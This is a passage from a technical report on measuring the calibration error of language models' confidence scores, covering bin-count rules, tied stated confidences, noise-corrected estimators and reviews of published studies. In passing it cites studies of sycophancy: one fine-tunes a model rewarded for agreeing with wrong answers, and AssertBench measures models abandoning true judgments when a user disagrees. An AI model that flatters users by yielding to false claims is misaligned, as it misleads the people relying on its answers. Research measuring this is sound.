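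A larger sample would not help any of these rules. The Scott and Freedman-Diaconis bin widths shrink towards zero as the number of answers grows, as long as the measures of spread are positive, but the example would still contain only seven distinct scores.

### What software does with a zero range

R and NumPy handle a zero interquartile range differently, and both have changed their methods. According to R Documentation's *Compute the Number of Classes for a Histogram*, R now tries pairs of percentiles further and further apart, up to the lowest and highest 1/512 of the data. If the difference is still zero, it uses Scott's rule. In the example, the 12.5th and 87.5th percentiles are 0.90 and 1, so R would find a positive range, but that range is again the distance between two repeated values. An older version of the R Documentation describes a fallback based on the median distance from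 the median, with a single bin if that is also zero. The example would get a single bin under this method, because more than half of the answers are at the median.

NumPy's Freedman-Diaconis setting uses one bin when the rule gives a width of zero. Its automatic setting used to switch to Sturges's rule in that case, which gives 11 bins for 1,000 answers. In version 2.3.0, NumPy (2025) changed the automatic setting to avoid running out of memory on data with little variation. That setting now has a minimum Freedman-Diaconis width, equal to the range of the data divided by $2\sqrt{n}$. It uses this minimum when the width is zero, so the same 1,000 answers now get 64 bins over the range of the data.

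The number of bins can also depend on whether the scores are stored as fractions or whole numbers, because NumPy never uses a bin width below 1 for whole-number data. With 8,000 answers and an interquartile range of five points, the Freedman-Diaconis rule gives a width of 0.005 for scores stored as fractions, or 200 bins across the whole scale. If the scores are stored as whole numbers from 0 to 100, the rule gives a width of 0.5, which NumPy raises to 1, so there are only 100 bins.

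### Which values share a bin

The number of bins affects calibration error here only by determining which values share a bin. Adding outcomes to the example shows this effect. The last column shows how many more answers were right than the scores implied.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Sum of scores | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 180 | 200 | −20 |
| 95 | 580 | 561 | 551 | +10 |
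| 90 | 120 | 114 | 108 | +6 |
| 85 | 40 | 32 | 34 | −2 |
| 80 | 30 | 21 | 24 | −3 |
| 70 | 20 | 13 | 14 | −1 |
| 50 | 10 | 4 | 5 | −1 |

The model is overconfident at 100 and slightly underconfident at 90 and 95. These three values contribute 0.036 to the absolute calibration error in separate bins, but only 0.004 in a shared bin, because their differences partly cancel and add up to −4.

With ten equal-width bins, the result depends on which edge each bin includes. If bins include their lower edge, as in NumPy, a score of 0.90 falls in the top bin with 0.95 and 1. If they include their upper edge, 0.90 falls in the bin below, with 0.85.

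| Equal-width bins | Estimate if bins include their lower edge | Estimate if bins include their upper edge |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.019 |
| 15 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| 20 | 0.023 | 0.043 |
| 21 or more | 0.043 | 0.043 |

The highest figure is almost four times the lowest, for the same answers. With 21 or more bins, each bin is narrower than the 0.05 gap between neighboring values, so each value has its own bin and the estimate stops changing. With continuous scores, by contrast, extra bins keep adding noise bias. Scott's 41 bins and Stone's 100 both give 0.043, as do the 11 and 64 bins from NumPy's two automatic settings. The single bin from NumPy's Freedman-Diaconis setting gives 0.011.

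The table assumes exact arithmetic, which computers don't use. In the usual double-precision format, 19 times 0.05 comes out slightly above 0.95. A program that calculates its bin edges this way would put a score of 0.95 in the bin below the edge, even if its bins are supposed to include their lower edge. Round scores are especially prone to this because many of them fall on edges. Agreement among ten samples is an extreme case, because with ten bins every possible score is an edge.

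Dai and Wang tested how the number of bins affects GPT-5.2's calibration error on MMLU. In the text they describe a change of about 13% between 10 and 20 bins, but in their table the error rises from 0.082 with 10 bins to 0.095 with 15 and 0.102 with 20, an increase of 24%. For LLaMA-4-Maverick it rises from 0.115 to 0.145, or 26%.

Going from 10 to 20 bins splits each bin in half, and the estimate can rise only if the two halves of a bin have gaps of opposite sign, which cancel when the bin is whole. The increase is twice the smaller of the two halves' contributions. GPT-5.2's rise of 0.020 on 1,000 questions therefore means that with 10 bins, a surplus of about ten right answers cancelled a shortfall of the same size. The test doesn't show how much of this was due to chance.

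When Dai and Wang asked for confidence on a scale from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 100, GPT-5.2's error was lower with all three numbers of bins and rose less, from 0.051 to 0.058. They recommend the scale from 0 to 20. The models still preferred multiples of five on it, but less strongly.

Dai and Wang's finding that models repeat a few values seems sound, since Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern in other models. But some of Dai and Wang's other figures are inconsistent. They report that Gemini's scores rank a right answer above a wrong one 79% of the time. Based on their other figures, the rate could be at most about 62%, counting a tie as half, because so many of Gemini's answers are tied at 100 and so many of those are wrong.

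### Equal-mass bins and ties

When many answers share a score, equal-mass bins are impossible unless the software splits those answers between bins. In the example, each of ten equal-mass bins should hold 100 answers. Five bins would contain only answers at 95, and a sixth would contain another 80 answers at 95 and 20 at 90.

Splitting an atom adds noise but no information, because all of its pieces have the same score and the same true success rate. Randomly splitting the tied answers into $k$ equal pieces multiplies the noise bias of a calibrated atom by $\sqrt{k}$ for the absolute error and by $k$ for the squared error. For example, if the true success rate at 95 is exactly 95%, the 580 answers add about 0.004 to the absolute error on average as one group, and about 0.010 as six equal pieces.

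Splitting ties in file order can be worse. Test sets often list questions by subject, and many sorting methods leave tied answers in their original order. Suppose the first 290 answers at 95 come from easy subjects and are all right, while the other 290 come from harder ones and 90% are right. Together, 95% are right, so they are perfectly calibrated. If they are split in file order, the accuracy of each piece is 5 points above or below the stated confidence, and the atom adds 0.029 to the error. The added error reflects a real difference between subjects, but calibration error is not supposed to measure that difference, and the added error would disappear if someone shuffled the file.

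The alternative is to keep tied scores in the same bin. A program can calculate the bin edges as percentiles of the scores and drop duplicate edges. In the example, this leaves four occupied bins out of ten, with one each for 100, 95 and 90, and one for everything lower. The estimate is 0.043.

The choice between equal-width and equal-mass bins can substantially change the calibration error measured for stated confidences. With ten bins on MMLU, Dai and Wang found an error of 0.082 for GPT-5.2 with equal-width bins and 0.051 with equal-mass bins. For LLaMA-4-Maverick, the errors were 0.115 and 0.078. On the scale from 0 to 20, the errors from the two methods differed by less than 0.01.

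The choice changed a ranking in Ibrahim and Zaki's test. They compared the 19 language models with Jev, a commercial "decision model" that returns a probability for each possible label instead of text. The tasks came from social science, such as labeling the stance of a tweet or the empathy in a reply, and had at most 500 items each. DeepSeek V3.2 gave a negative confidence on 55% of the items. Ibrahim and Zaki treated these answers as refusals to estimate and left them out of the calibration results.

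With 15 equal-width bins, Jev had a median calibration error of 0.157 over the 15 main tasks. Three Claude models had lower errors with stated confidences: Opus 5 at 0.066, Fable 5.1 at 0.073 and Sonnet 5 at 0.075. With equal-mass bins their lead narrowed and Sonnet 5 fell slightly behind Jev, but Opus 5 stayed ahead with every type of bin.

With tests this small, the equal-width bins could plausibly have hidden real errors, or the equal-mass bins could have added noise, and this result doesn't show which. With 500 items, 15 equal-mass bins hold about 33 each. If 65% of the answers in every bin are right, noise alone gives a calibrated model an average error of about 0.066. If its scores fell into five groups of equal size instead, it would be 0.038. The ranking of Opus 5 is more reliable than that of Sonnet 5 because it doesn't depend on the type of bin.

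### One group per stated value

The natural alternative is to stop choosing bins and make one group for each distinct value. There is no binning loss, because the gap can't vary within a group whose members all have the same score. The only bias left is noise. For a calibrated model with $n_j$ answers at each score $z_j$, it is approximately

$$0.8\sum_j \frac{n_j}{n}\sqrt{\frac{z_j(1-z_j)}{n_j}}.$$

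In the example, this comes to 0.013 with seven groups. About half of it comes from the 100 answers with stated confidence below 90, because small groups are noisy. Only ten answers have a stated confidence of 50, so their observed accuracy has a standard deviation of 16 points.

Pooling the rare values reduces the noise. If the four lowest values form one group with a mean score of 0.77, a calibrated model's average estimate is 0.010:

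| Group | Answers | Noise bias |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 0 |
| 95 | 580 | 0.0042 |
| 90 | 120 | 0.0026 |
| 85 and below | 100 | 0.0033 |

The group at 100 adds no noise bias because a calibrated model would never be wrong there. Even one wrong answer at 100 proves the model is miscalibrated at that score. Pooling makes a larger difference for the squared error, cutting the noise bias from 0.00089 to 0.00030.

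The estimate for the example is 0.043 with or without pooling, well above either noise level. Nearly half of it comes from the answers with a stated confidence of 100, where the model is overconfident by 10 points.

With ten times as many answers, the noise bias under pooling would fall from 0.010 to about 0.003. It shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ because the number of groups doesn't change as the sample grows. For continuous scores, the bins also have to become narrower, so Futami and Fujisawa's bound on the error shrinks only in proportion to $n^{-1/3}$.

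Pooling the rare values brings back a small binning problem. If the model were underconfident at 50 and overconfident at 85, the two gaps would partly cancel in the pooled group. The effect on the calibration error is limited because the group holds only a tenth of the answers. Pooling also requires a cutoff for which values count as rare. A minimum of 100 answers per group is one reasonable choice, since it keeps the standard deviation of each group's accuracy at or below 5 percentage points.

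Grouping answers by stated confidence also hides differences between answers with the same score. Wang and colleagues tested a Qwen3-8B model after reinforcement learning for calibration. Its success rate was 39.1% lower on one set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. If a researcher combined the two sets, underconfidence on the easier problems could offset overconfidence on the harder ones within each stated value. Estimating calibration error separately for each set would avoid this.

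The method works only if the scores repeat. With token probabilities, almost every answer would form its own group, making the estimate nearly useless. Averaging several stated confidences for the same question also makes scores repeat less often. The mean of ten multiples of 0.05 is a multiple of 0.005, so it can take 201 different values between 0 and 1. If 1,000 answers were spread evenly over those values, each group would hold about five, and an evaluator would have to combine neighboring values into bins again.

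## How bin-count rules have performed on real scores

Published tests of bin-count rules on calibration data are rare. The closest to a direct test of the Scott and Freedman-Diaconis rules seems to be Honcharenko and Solovei's 2023 paper, *Optimal bin number for histogram binning method to calibrate binary probabilities*, which applied both rules to scores from conventional classifiers. However, the paper used them to recalibrate the scores, not to measure calibration error. Histogram binning normally sorts scores into bins and replaces each score with the share of positive outcomes in its bin.

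### A direct test on 250 scores

Honcharenko and Solovei generated two datasets of 1,000 examples, one from a skewed distribution and one from a normal one. They trained a naive Bayes classifier and a random forest on each. They describe an 80/20 split, which would leave 200 test scores, but their printed counts add up to 250. The table shows the number of bins each rule gave and the resulting Brier score, which is the average squared difference between score and outcome (lower is better).

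| Data and classifier | Freedman-Diaconis bins | Scott bins | Brier score, 10 bins | Brier score, Freedman-Diaconis | Brier score, Scott |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed, naive Bayes | 60 | 14 | 0.2619 | 0.2614 | 0.2615 |
| Skewed, random forest | 9 | 8 | 0.2853 | 0.2812 | 0.2795 |
| Normal, naive Bayes | 12 | 8 | 0.2409 | 0.2424 | 0.2450 |
| Normal, random forest | 6 | 6 | 0.2008 | 0.1961 | 0.1961 |

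The rules disagreed widely only in the first row. Most of those scores formed a narrow peak, but a few were far from it, so the interquartile range was 0.035 while the standard deviation was 0.086. Honcharenko and Solovei concluded that ten bins are not always best and recommended trying several rules and keeping the one with the lowest errors.

The results are too weak to support much of this. No rule changed the Brier score by more than 0.006, and ten bins did best in the third row. On the skewed data, every Brier score is worse than the 0.25 that a constant score of 0.5 would get. Honcharenko and Solovei also picked the best rule using the same test scores and metrics they reported, so the winner looks better partly by chance.

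Their calibration errors, between 0.0001 and 0.0006, are implausibly small. If about half the outcomes are positive, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an error of about 0.06 from noise alone, with ten bins and scores like those in the first row. This may be because the printed formula weights each bin by its width instead of its number of scores, then divides by the sample size.

The printed algorithm also has problems. It replaces each score with the average score in its bin and never uses the outcomes. Each bin's mean score stays the same, so the calibration error measured with those bins can't change. The algorithm also spreads the bins over the whole scale from 0 to 1, although Honcharenko and Solovei calculated the number of bins from the range of the scores. In the first row, the Freedman-Diaconis width is 0.011, but 60 bins over the whole scale are each 0.017 wide.

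Even without these problems, the best number of bins for recalibration would usually be wrong for measurement. Histogram binning gives all the answers in a bin the same new score, so wide bins lose any variation in the calibration curve $g(z)$. A calibration estimate loses only variation in the gap $r(z)$. If we repeat the earlier calculation for recalibration and minimize the sum of squared bias and variance, the best width satisfies

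$$h^3 = \frac{6V}{n\,E[g'(Z)^2]}.$$

For a perfectly calibrated model with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, $V = 1/6$ and the slope of $g$ is 1, so the best width is $n^{-1/3}$. The Freedman-Diaconis rule gives the same width because the interquartile range is 0.5. With 250 scores, that is about six bins. The match is a coincidence, because the rule would still give six bins if accuracy were the same at every score, in which case one bin would be enough. However, one bin is best for measuring this perfectly calibrated model's calibration error.

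### Doane's and Sturges's rules in published work

Some calibration papers have used histogram rules without testing them. In *A Consistent and Differentiable L_p Canonical Calibration Error Estimator*, Popordanoska, Sayer and Blaschko (2022) used Doane's formula to choose the number of bins for an ordinary binned estimate, which they compared with their own kernel-based estimator. The formula gave 13 bins per class for three-class image classifiers, and typically 6 to 11 in a related experiment.

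Popordanoska and colleagues describe the results of Doane's formula as optimal values, but the formula, which adjusts Sturges's rule for skewed data, doesn't minimize any error. It is also meant for a single variable, while they were mainly interested in the calibration of all the class probabilities together. With three classes, each prediction is a point in a triangle, and dividing each side into 13 parts would make 169 cells. For the calibration of the top answer alone, the same paper uses 15 equal-mass bins.

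*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, from April 2026, uses Sturges's rule so that the number of bins is not a free choice. For 1,000 multiple-choice questions, the rule gives 11 bins, which the study makes equal-mass, with about 91 answers each. But Sturges derived the rule from a histogram whose counts form a bell curve, and equal-mass bins all have the same count, so his reasoning doesn't apply.

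The number of bins itself did little harm. The study compared the language model Qwen3-8B with two fine-tuned versions, one trained on trivia questions and one rewarded for agreeing with wrong answers. Their calibration errors were 0.097, 0.099 and 0.103. With 11 bins and an accuracy of about 55%, a calibrated model would show an error of only about 0.04 from noise, so all three models were probably miscalibrated.

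Each model's calibration error has a 95% confidence interval about 0.05 wide, and the difference between the first and last models is not statistically significant ($p = 0.38$). The models stayed in the same order with 15 or 32 bins, but this is weak support for the order, because the check reuses the same 1,000 questions and doesn't test whether the order would hold on new ones.

### Four bin counts on sentiment classifiers

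Chatterjee and Barber ran a more informative test, using four published language models that classify reviews as positive or negative. Two were versions of BERT and DistilBERT fine-tuned on SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews. The others were a RoBERTa model for the sentiment of tweets and a multilingual BERT model that predicts star ratings. For these last two, Chatterjee and Barber added up the probabilities of the positive classes to get a single score.

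They ran each model on 50,000 Amazon reviews and drew samples of 100 to 10,000 from the results. On each sample they computed the squared calibration error with four different numbers of bins, then divided each error by a reference value from all 50,000 reviews. They repeated this 100 times for each sample size and averaged the ratios.

| Reviews in sample | Fixed number | $n^{1/3}$ | $\sqrt{n}$ | $n/20$ |
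|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 32 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 22 | 100 | 500 |

No bin count worked well in every case. Ten bins gave good estimates for the RoBERTa and multilingual models but inconsistent ones for the two SST-2 models. Estimates for the SST-2 models still had a noticeable bias with $n^{1/3}$ bins. With $\sqrt{n}$ bins, the estimates gradually approached the reference value as the samples grew, but with $n/20$ bins they stayed too high at every sample size.

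The results for the SST-2 models suggest that $n^{1/3}$ bins were too few. The estimate with $n^{1/3}$ bins has less noise bias than the one with $\sqrt{n}$, so if it is still further from the reference, binning loss is the likely cause. The right constant in front of $n^{1/3}$ depends on the model, and Chatterjee and Barber set it to 1.

They did not test the Scott and Freedman-Diaconis rules, but we can estimate how many bins each would have given. If the scores cluster near 0 and 1 in about equal numbers, as they often do for classifiers of this kind, the interquartile range is close to 1 and the standard deviation is close to 0.5. For 10,000 reviews, the Freedman-Diaconis rule would then give about 11 bins and Scott's rule about 13, roughly half of $n^{1/3}$. Both rules would probably have done about as badly on the SST-2 models as the fixed ten bins.

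The test is limited because its reference value is also a binned estimate. Chatterjee and Barber corrected it for noise and based it on a much larger sample, but it would still miss any miscalibration finer than its bins. The pattern was similar in their simulations, where they could calculate the true error, and estimates with $n^{1/3}$ and $\sqrt{n}$ bins needed larger samples as the calibration curve became more complicated. Their own bin-free estimator was closer to the target in both the simulations and the review data.

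### A fixed number of answers per bin

The estimates with $n/20$ bins stay too high because each bin holds 20 reviews on average, however large the sample. Some language-model benchmarks also fix the number of answers per bin. In *AssertBench*, Lee and Chowdhary (2025) tested whether models stick to their judgment of a true statement when a user says it is true or false. They asked each model for a confidence from 0 to 100, sorted the answers by confidence and put 50 in each bin, which gives 40 bins for 2,000 statements. Their metric is the square root of the average squared gap.

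A metric like this has a noise floor that more data can't lower. Let each bin hold $m$ answers with a true success rate of $g$. For a perfectly calibrated model, the average squared gap in every bin is just the variance of the observed accuracy, so the metric comes out at about

$$\sqrt{\frac{g(1-g)}{m}}.$$

The formula does not include the sample size $n$, because extra answers go into extra bins. With 50 answers per bin and an accuracy of 50%, the floor is $\sqrt{0.25/50} = 0.071$, or 7.1 percentage points. The table compares this floor with the one for 15 equal-mass bins at the same accuracy.

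| Answers | 50 per bin | 100 per bin | 15 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 7.1 points | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 2,000 | 7.1 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| 20,000 | 7.1 | 5.0 | 1.4 |
| 200,000 | 7.1 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

Like other bias caused by noise, the floor depends on accuracy. With 50 answers per bin, it falls to 5.7 points at 80% accuracy and 3.1 points at 95%.

The floor matters less when the calibration error is large, because the two add as squares. At 50% accuracy, a true error of 30 points would be measured as about 31, and a true error of 3 points as nearly 8. Lee and Chowdhary's main comparisons therefore hold up despite the floor. The calibration error of OpenAI's o3-mini was about 68 points higher when the user called a true statement false than when the user called it true. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the difference was about 15 points. But the metric would be a poor way to check whether a model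 is well calibrated, or to compare two models that nearly are.

Stated confidences make the problem worse because this method splits tied answers between bins. If 800 of the 2,000 answers have a confidence of 95, they fill about 16 bins, and their squared noise is about 16 times what it would be in a single bin.

### When the number of bins changes the result

A few papers have recomputed their calibration errors with different numbers of bins. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has the largest comparison in this report. It tested Llama 3 and the multilingual model Aya on multiple-choice questions in 15 languages, with 1,000 questions per language.

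For Llama 3, the average calibration error in the 14 languages other than English was 17.87% with 5 bins, but between 22.83% and 23.27% with 10, 15, 20 and 25. The jump from 5 to 10 bins is too large to be mostly noise, because noise adds little to an error of this size. Five bins were probably wide enough for large gaps between confidence and accuracy to cancel when they had opposite signs. The error is stable from 10 bins upward, but it falls from 23.12% with 10 bins to 22.83% with 20. Splitting every bin in half can't lower the absolute error, so these two figures can't both come from the same scores with exactly nested bins.

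In English, Llama 3 was much better calibrated, and its measured error kept rising, from 3.21% with 5 bins to 6.07% with 25. Noise could account for most of this increase. With 1,000 questions and Llama 3's accuracy, a perfectly calibrated model would have an average measured error of up to about 2.4% with 5 bins and 5.3% with 25.

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared three kinds of confidence score on the same 842 questions, using small Qwen2.5 models. The scores came from the model's stated confidence, the agreement among ten sampled answers, and a probe, which is a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The table combines these results with those of Zhou and colleagues, sorted by the error with 10 bins.

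| Scores | Error, 10 bins | Error, 15 bins | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, stated confidence | 3.26% | 3.66% | +12% |
| Qwen2.5, internal probe | 3.38% | 5.00% | +48% |
| Llama 3, English | 4.61% | 5.04% | +9% |
| Qwen2.5, agreement | 6.80% | 7.04% | +4% |
| Aya, English | 20.66% | 20.34% | −2% |
| Llama 3, other languages | 23.12% | 23.27% | +1% |
| Aya, other languages | 26.77% | 27.45% | +3% |

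The relative change is largest for the smallest errors, as the theory of noise bias predicts, though this is partly because the same change is a larger fraction of a smaller number. Six of the seven errors moved by less than 0.7 points, and the probe's moved by more than one. Seven rows from two papers are too few to establish a general rule, but they suggest that going from 10 to 15 bins rarely matters for a model with a calibration error of 20 points.

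If a model is off by 3 points, its error may not be distinguishable from zero. With 842 questions, a perfectly calibrated probe could have an average error of up to about 3.4 points with 10 bins and 4.2 with 15. The measured values of 3.38 and 5.00 are not far from these. Stated confidence ranks ahead of the probe with both bin counts, but the two look equally well calibrated with 10 bins, while stated confidence appears clearly better with 15.

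Changing the number of bins did not change a ranking in any of these comparisons. Llama 3 and Aya were both better calibrated in English than in the other languages with every number of bins. Claude Sonnet 5 fell slightly behind Jev in Ibrahim and Zaki's test because the type of bin changed. The choice of metric had a much larger effect in Ghosh and colleagues' results. The Brier score, which needs no bins, reverses the order that calibration error gives their three kinds of score, putting agreement first and stated confidence last. Stated confidence had a low calibration error mainly because it stayed close to the average accuracy of 28%, and it was the worst of the three at separating right answers from wrong ones.

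The number of bins can still reverse a ranking when two models have similar calibration errors but different accuracies. Suppose model A is perfectly calibrated and correct about half the time at every score, while model B is correct about 95% of the time and always 3 points overconfident. Each answers 1,000 questions, and we use equal-mass bins. With five bins, the estimated calibration error averages 2.8 points for A and 3.0 for B, which is the correct order. The averages are 4.0 and 3.2 with ten bins, and 4.9 and 3.3 with fifteen, so in both cases the perfectly calibrated model looks worse.

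## Estimators that correct for binning or avoid it

The number of bins matters much less if an evaluator estimates the noise bias from the test data and subtracts it. Other methods derive the bins from the data, or replace bins with pairs of neighboring answers or a smooth curve. Some of these still require a setting that has the same effect as a bin width, and some work poorly when scores repeat.

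### Subtracting the noise

The corrected version of the squared estimate is

$$\sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\left[\bigl(\text{accuracy}_b - \text{mean confidence}_b\bigr)^2 - \frac{\text{accuracy}_b\,(1-\text{accuracy}_b)}{n_b - 1}\right].$$

The subtracted term estimates the variance of the bin's observed accuracy, which causes the noise bias. For the twenty made-up answers in five bins, the ordinary squared estimate is 0.0473. The subtracted terms add up to 0.0550, so the corrected estimate is −0.0077. This is below zero, the smallest possible true squared error, so the twenty answers give no sign of miscalibration beyond what noise would produce.

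Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error*, use a closely related formula that multiplies the errors of different answers in the same bin:

$$T = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{b:\,n_b \ge 2} \frac{1}{n_b - 1}\sum_{i \ne j \text{ in } b} (Y_i - Z_i)(Y_j - Z_j).$$

The ordinary estimate squares each bin's average error, which multiplies each answer's error by itself and by the errors of the other answers in the bin. The self-products are never negative, and they cause the noise bias. Different answers have independent outcomes, so the product of their errors has no such bias. When all the answers in a bin share one score, the two corrected formulas give the same result.

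The correction does not remove binning loss, so the corrected estimate is slightly too low on average. The table uses the earlier example with 1,000 answers, scores from 0.5 to 1 and a true squared error of 0.0033.

| Bins from 0.5 to 1 | Ordinary estimate, average | Corrected estimate, average | Corrected estimate, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0035 | 0.0030 | 0.0016 |
| 10 | 0.0051 | 0.0033 | 0.0017 |
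| 20 | 0.0069 | 0.0033 | 0.0019 |
| 50 | 0.0123 | 0.0033 | 0.0024 |

With the correction, the ten bins from the two histogram rules work well here.

Kumar and colleagues, who took their correction formula from meteorology, proved that estimating the squared error to within half its value takes a sample roughly proportional to $\sqrt{B}$ with the correction, rather than to the number of bins $B$ without it. The ordinary estimate's noise bias grows like $B/n$. The errors that remain after the correction vary in sign, so they partly cancel and grow only like $\sqrt{B}/n$. Going from 10 to 1,000 bins therefore requires about 100 times as many answers without the correction and 10 times as many with it.

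The proof assumes that the model gives only $B$ different scores, each to at least $1/(2B)$ of the answers. Kumar and colleagues tested the formula on a recalibrated image classifier by repeatedly sampling from 7,000 pictures. The corrected estimates were much closer to the error on the full set than the uncorrected ones, especially with small samples or 100 bins per class.

### How many bins the correction allows

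Sun and colleagues derive an order for the number of bins from the mean squared error of the corrected estimate. They assume that the gap satisfies

$$|r(z) - r(z')| \le L\,|z - z'|^s, \qquad 0 < s \le 1,$$

where $s$ measures smoothness. A gap with a limited slope has $s = 1$. The binning loss is then at most of order $B^{-2s}$, and the mean squared error for top-answer confidence is at most of order

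$$B^{-4s} + \frac{B}{n^2} + \frac{1}{n}.$$

The first term falls with more bins and the second rises. They balance when $B^{4s+1}$ is proportional to $n^2$, so the best order is

$$B \propto n^{2/(4s+1)}.$$

For $s = 1$ this is $n^{2/5}$. With a constant of 1, that gives 16 bins for 1,000 answers and 40 for 10,000, compared with 10 and 22 under the $n^{1/3}$ rule for the ordinary estimate. The temperature gap from the section on piled-up scores behaves like $\sqrt{u}$ near the top of the scale, so $s = 1/2$ and the order is $n^{2/3}$, or 100 bins for 1,000 answers.

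The exact number of bins matters little, because the last term, $1/n$, doesn't depend on $B$. For $s = 1$, this term sets the order of the total error for any number of bins between about $n^{1/4}$ and $n$. But the term comes from the gap and disappears for a perfectly calibrated model, so extra bins only add scatter for such a model.

When scores pile up near 1, the correction works well with equal-mass bins. In the temperature example, where the true squared error is 0.0087, the corrected estimate averages about 0.0077 with 21 equal-width bins and about 0.0086 with 21 equal-mass bins. For stated confidences, each distinct value is a natural bin. In the example with seven values, the ordinary squared estimate is 0.0030 and the corrected one is 0.0020.

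### A confidence interval for the squared error

The corrected estimate has a different distribution for calibrated and miscalibrated models. Its scatter shrinks like $\sqrt{B}/n$ if the model is calibrated and like $1/\sqrt{n}$ if it is not. Sun and colleagues allow for both cases. For a 90% interval, the steps are:

1. Compute $T$, and replace it with zero if it is negative.
2. Estimate its standard error from the bins, using the spread of the squared gaps and the noise in each bin's errors.
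3. Set the upper end at $T$ plus 1.64 standard errors.
4. Set the lower end at $T$ minus 1.64 standard errors, provided that this is at least $T/2$. Otherwise subtract 1.28 standard errors, use $T/2$ if the result is higher than that, and never go below zero.
5. Include zero itself only if $T$ is less than 1.28 times the standard deviation that a calibrated model would produce.

Suppose a test with ten bins in the example above gives the true value, 0.0033. The standard error is about 0.0015, so the interval runs from 0.0014 to 0.0058. Taking square roots gives an interval of 3.7 to 7.6 percentage points around a true error of 5.8. A calibrated model's estimates would have a standard deviation of about 0.0008, so the interval excludes zero.

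The usual alternative is the bootstrap, which recomputes the estimate on samples drawn with replacement from the test set. In simulations with 100 answers, Sun and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals contained the true calibration error much less often than they should when that error was small. Duplicate answers in the resampled test sets are probably one reason. Multiplying an answer's error by its copy's error never gives a negative number, so the noise bias returns. For a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease, the bootstrap interval was 2.97% to 11.30%, which implies miscalibration. The interval from Sun and colleagues' own method was 0 to 8.27%, which includes zero calibration error.

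The theory requires the number of answers in every bin to grow and the share in the largest bin to shrink towards zero. A spike near 1 is acceptable if the lower bins don't stay nearly empty. In one simulation, about 68% of the scores were above 0.9, and the intervals still worked. Atoms break the second requirement. If 40% of the answers share one score, the bin containing that score always holds at least 40% of the answers. Sun and colleagues also tried the method on language models' stated confidences, which the theory doesn't cover.

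### Adding bins until accuracy stops rising

Roelofs and colleagues proposed a method that chooses the number of equal-mass bins automatically. It starts with one bin and adds one at a time, as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next. When accuracy first falls, the method goes back to the previous number of bins and computes the ordinary estimate.

With the twenty made-up answers, two bins of ten have accuracies of 0.5 and 0.7. Accuracy rises from the first bin to the second, so the sweep continues. Three bins of seven, seven and six answers have accuracies of 0.29, 0.86 and 0.67. Accuracy falls in the top bin, so the sweep returns two bins, with an absolute error of 0.15. The method treats this fall as noise, but the fall could also be real overconfidence at high scores.

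Roelofs and colleagues justify this with the result that a model trained by maximum likelihood on unlimited data should have a convex ROC curve. An ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, and it is convex exactly when the calibration curve never falls. The argument doesn't clearly apply to a language model's stated confidence, because most language models are trained to write text and get high scores from a grader, not to predict whether their own answers are right.

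The sweep can also fail when accuracy is flat. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0.6 to 1 and the model is right 80% of the time at every score. Its true absolute error is 0.10. With two bins, both have a true accuracy of 80%, so the lower bin has the higher measured accuracy in about half of all tests. The sweep then stops at one bin, where the mean score and the accuracy are both about 0.80 and the estimate is close to zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidences suggest that a nearly flat curve is realistic for language models.

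In their simulations of image classifiers, the sweep had a mean absolute bias of 0.35 percentage points, compared with 0.50 for the corrected estimate with 15 equal-mass bins. The corrected estimate did better for perfectly calibrated models, where the sweep uses too many bins. The simulated scores were heavily concentrated near 1, so crowding alone doesn't make the sweep fail. However, none of the calibration curves they fitted for the main comparison ever falls, so the simulations couldn't test what happens when that premise is false.

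Tied scores are a bigger problem. In the example with seven stated values, the sweep splits the 580 answers at 95 between bins. Three bins already fail because the middle bin, which holds only answers at 95, is more accurate than the top bin, which includes the overconfident answers at 100. The sweep therefore returns two bins and an absolute error of about 0.019, less than half the 0.043 obtained by giving each value its own group.

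*Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) used the sweep for all its calibration measurements on 30 open-weight language models and found that instruction tuning made calibration significantly worse. If tuning also flattened the relation between confidence and accuracy, the sweep would have used fewer bins for the tuned models and tended to understate their errors. The sweep therefore probably didn't create this result.

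### Multiplying the errors of neighboring answers

Chatterjee and Barber avoid bins by sorting the answers by score and multiplying each error by the next one:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\bigl(Y_{(i)} - Z_{(i)}\bigr)\bigl(Y_{(i+1)} - Z_{(i+1)}\bigr),$$

where $(i)$ marks the answer with the $i$-th lowest score. Neighbors have nearly the same score and so nearly the same gap, but independent outcomes. On average their product is therefore close to the squared gap.

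Here is the calculation for six made-up answers.

| Score | Outcome | Error | Product with next error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1 | +0.40 | −0.280 |
| 0.70 | 0 | −0.70 | +0.560 |
| 0.80 | 0 | −0.80 | +0.680 |
| 0.85 | 0 | −0.85 | −0.085 |
| 0.90 | 1 | +0.10 | −0.095 |
| 0.95 | 0 | −0.95 | |

The products add up to 0.78, so the estimate is 0.78/6 = 0.13. Multiplying each error by itself instead would give 0.49, which is the ordinary squared estimate with one bin per answer.

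The average of the rank estimate is never above the true squared error. Chatterjee and Barber prove that it falls short by at most

$$\frac{\text{total variation of } r + 1}{n},$$

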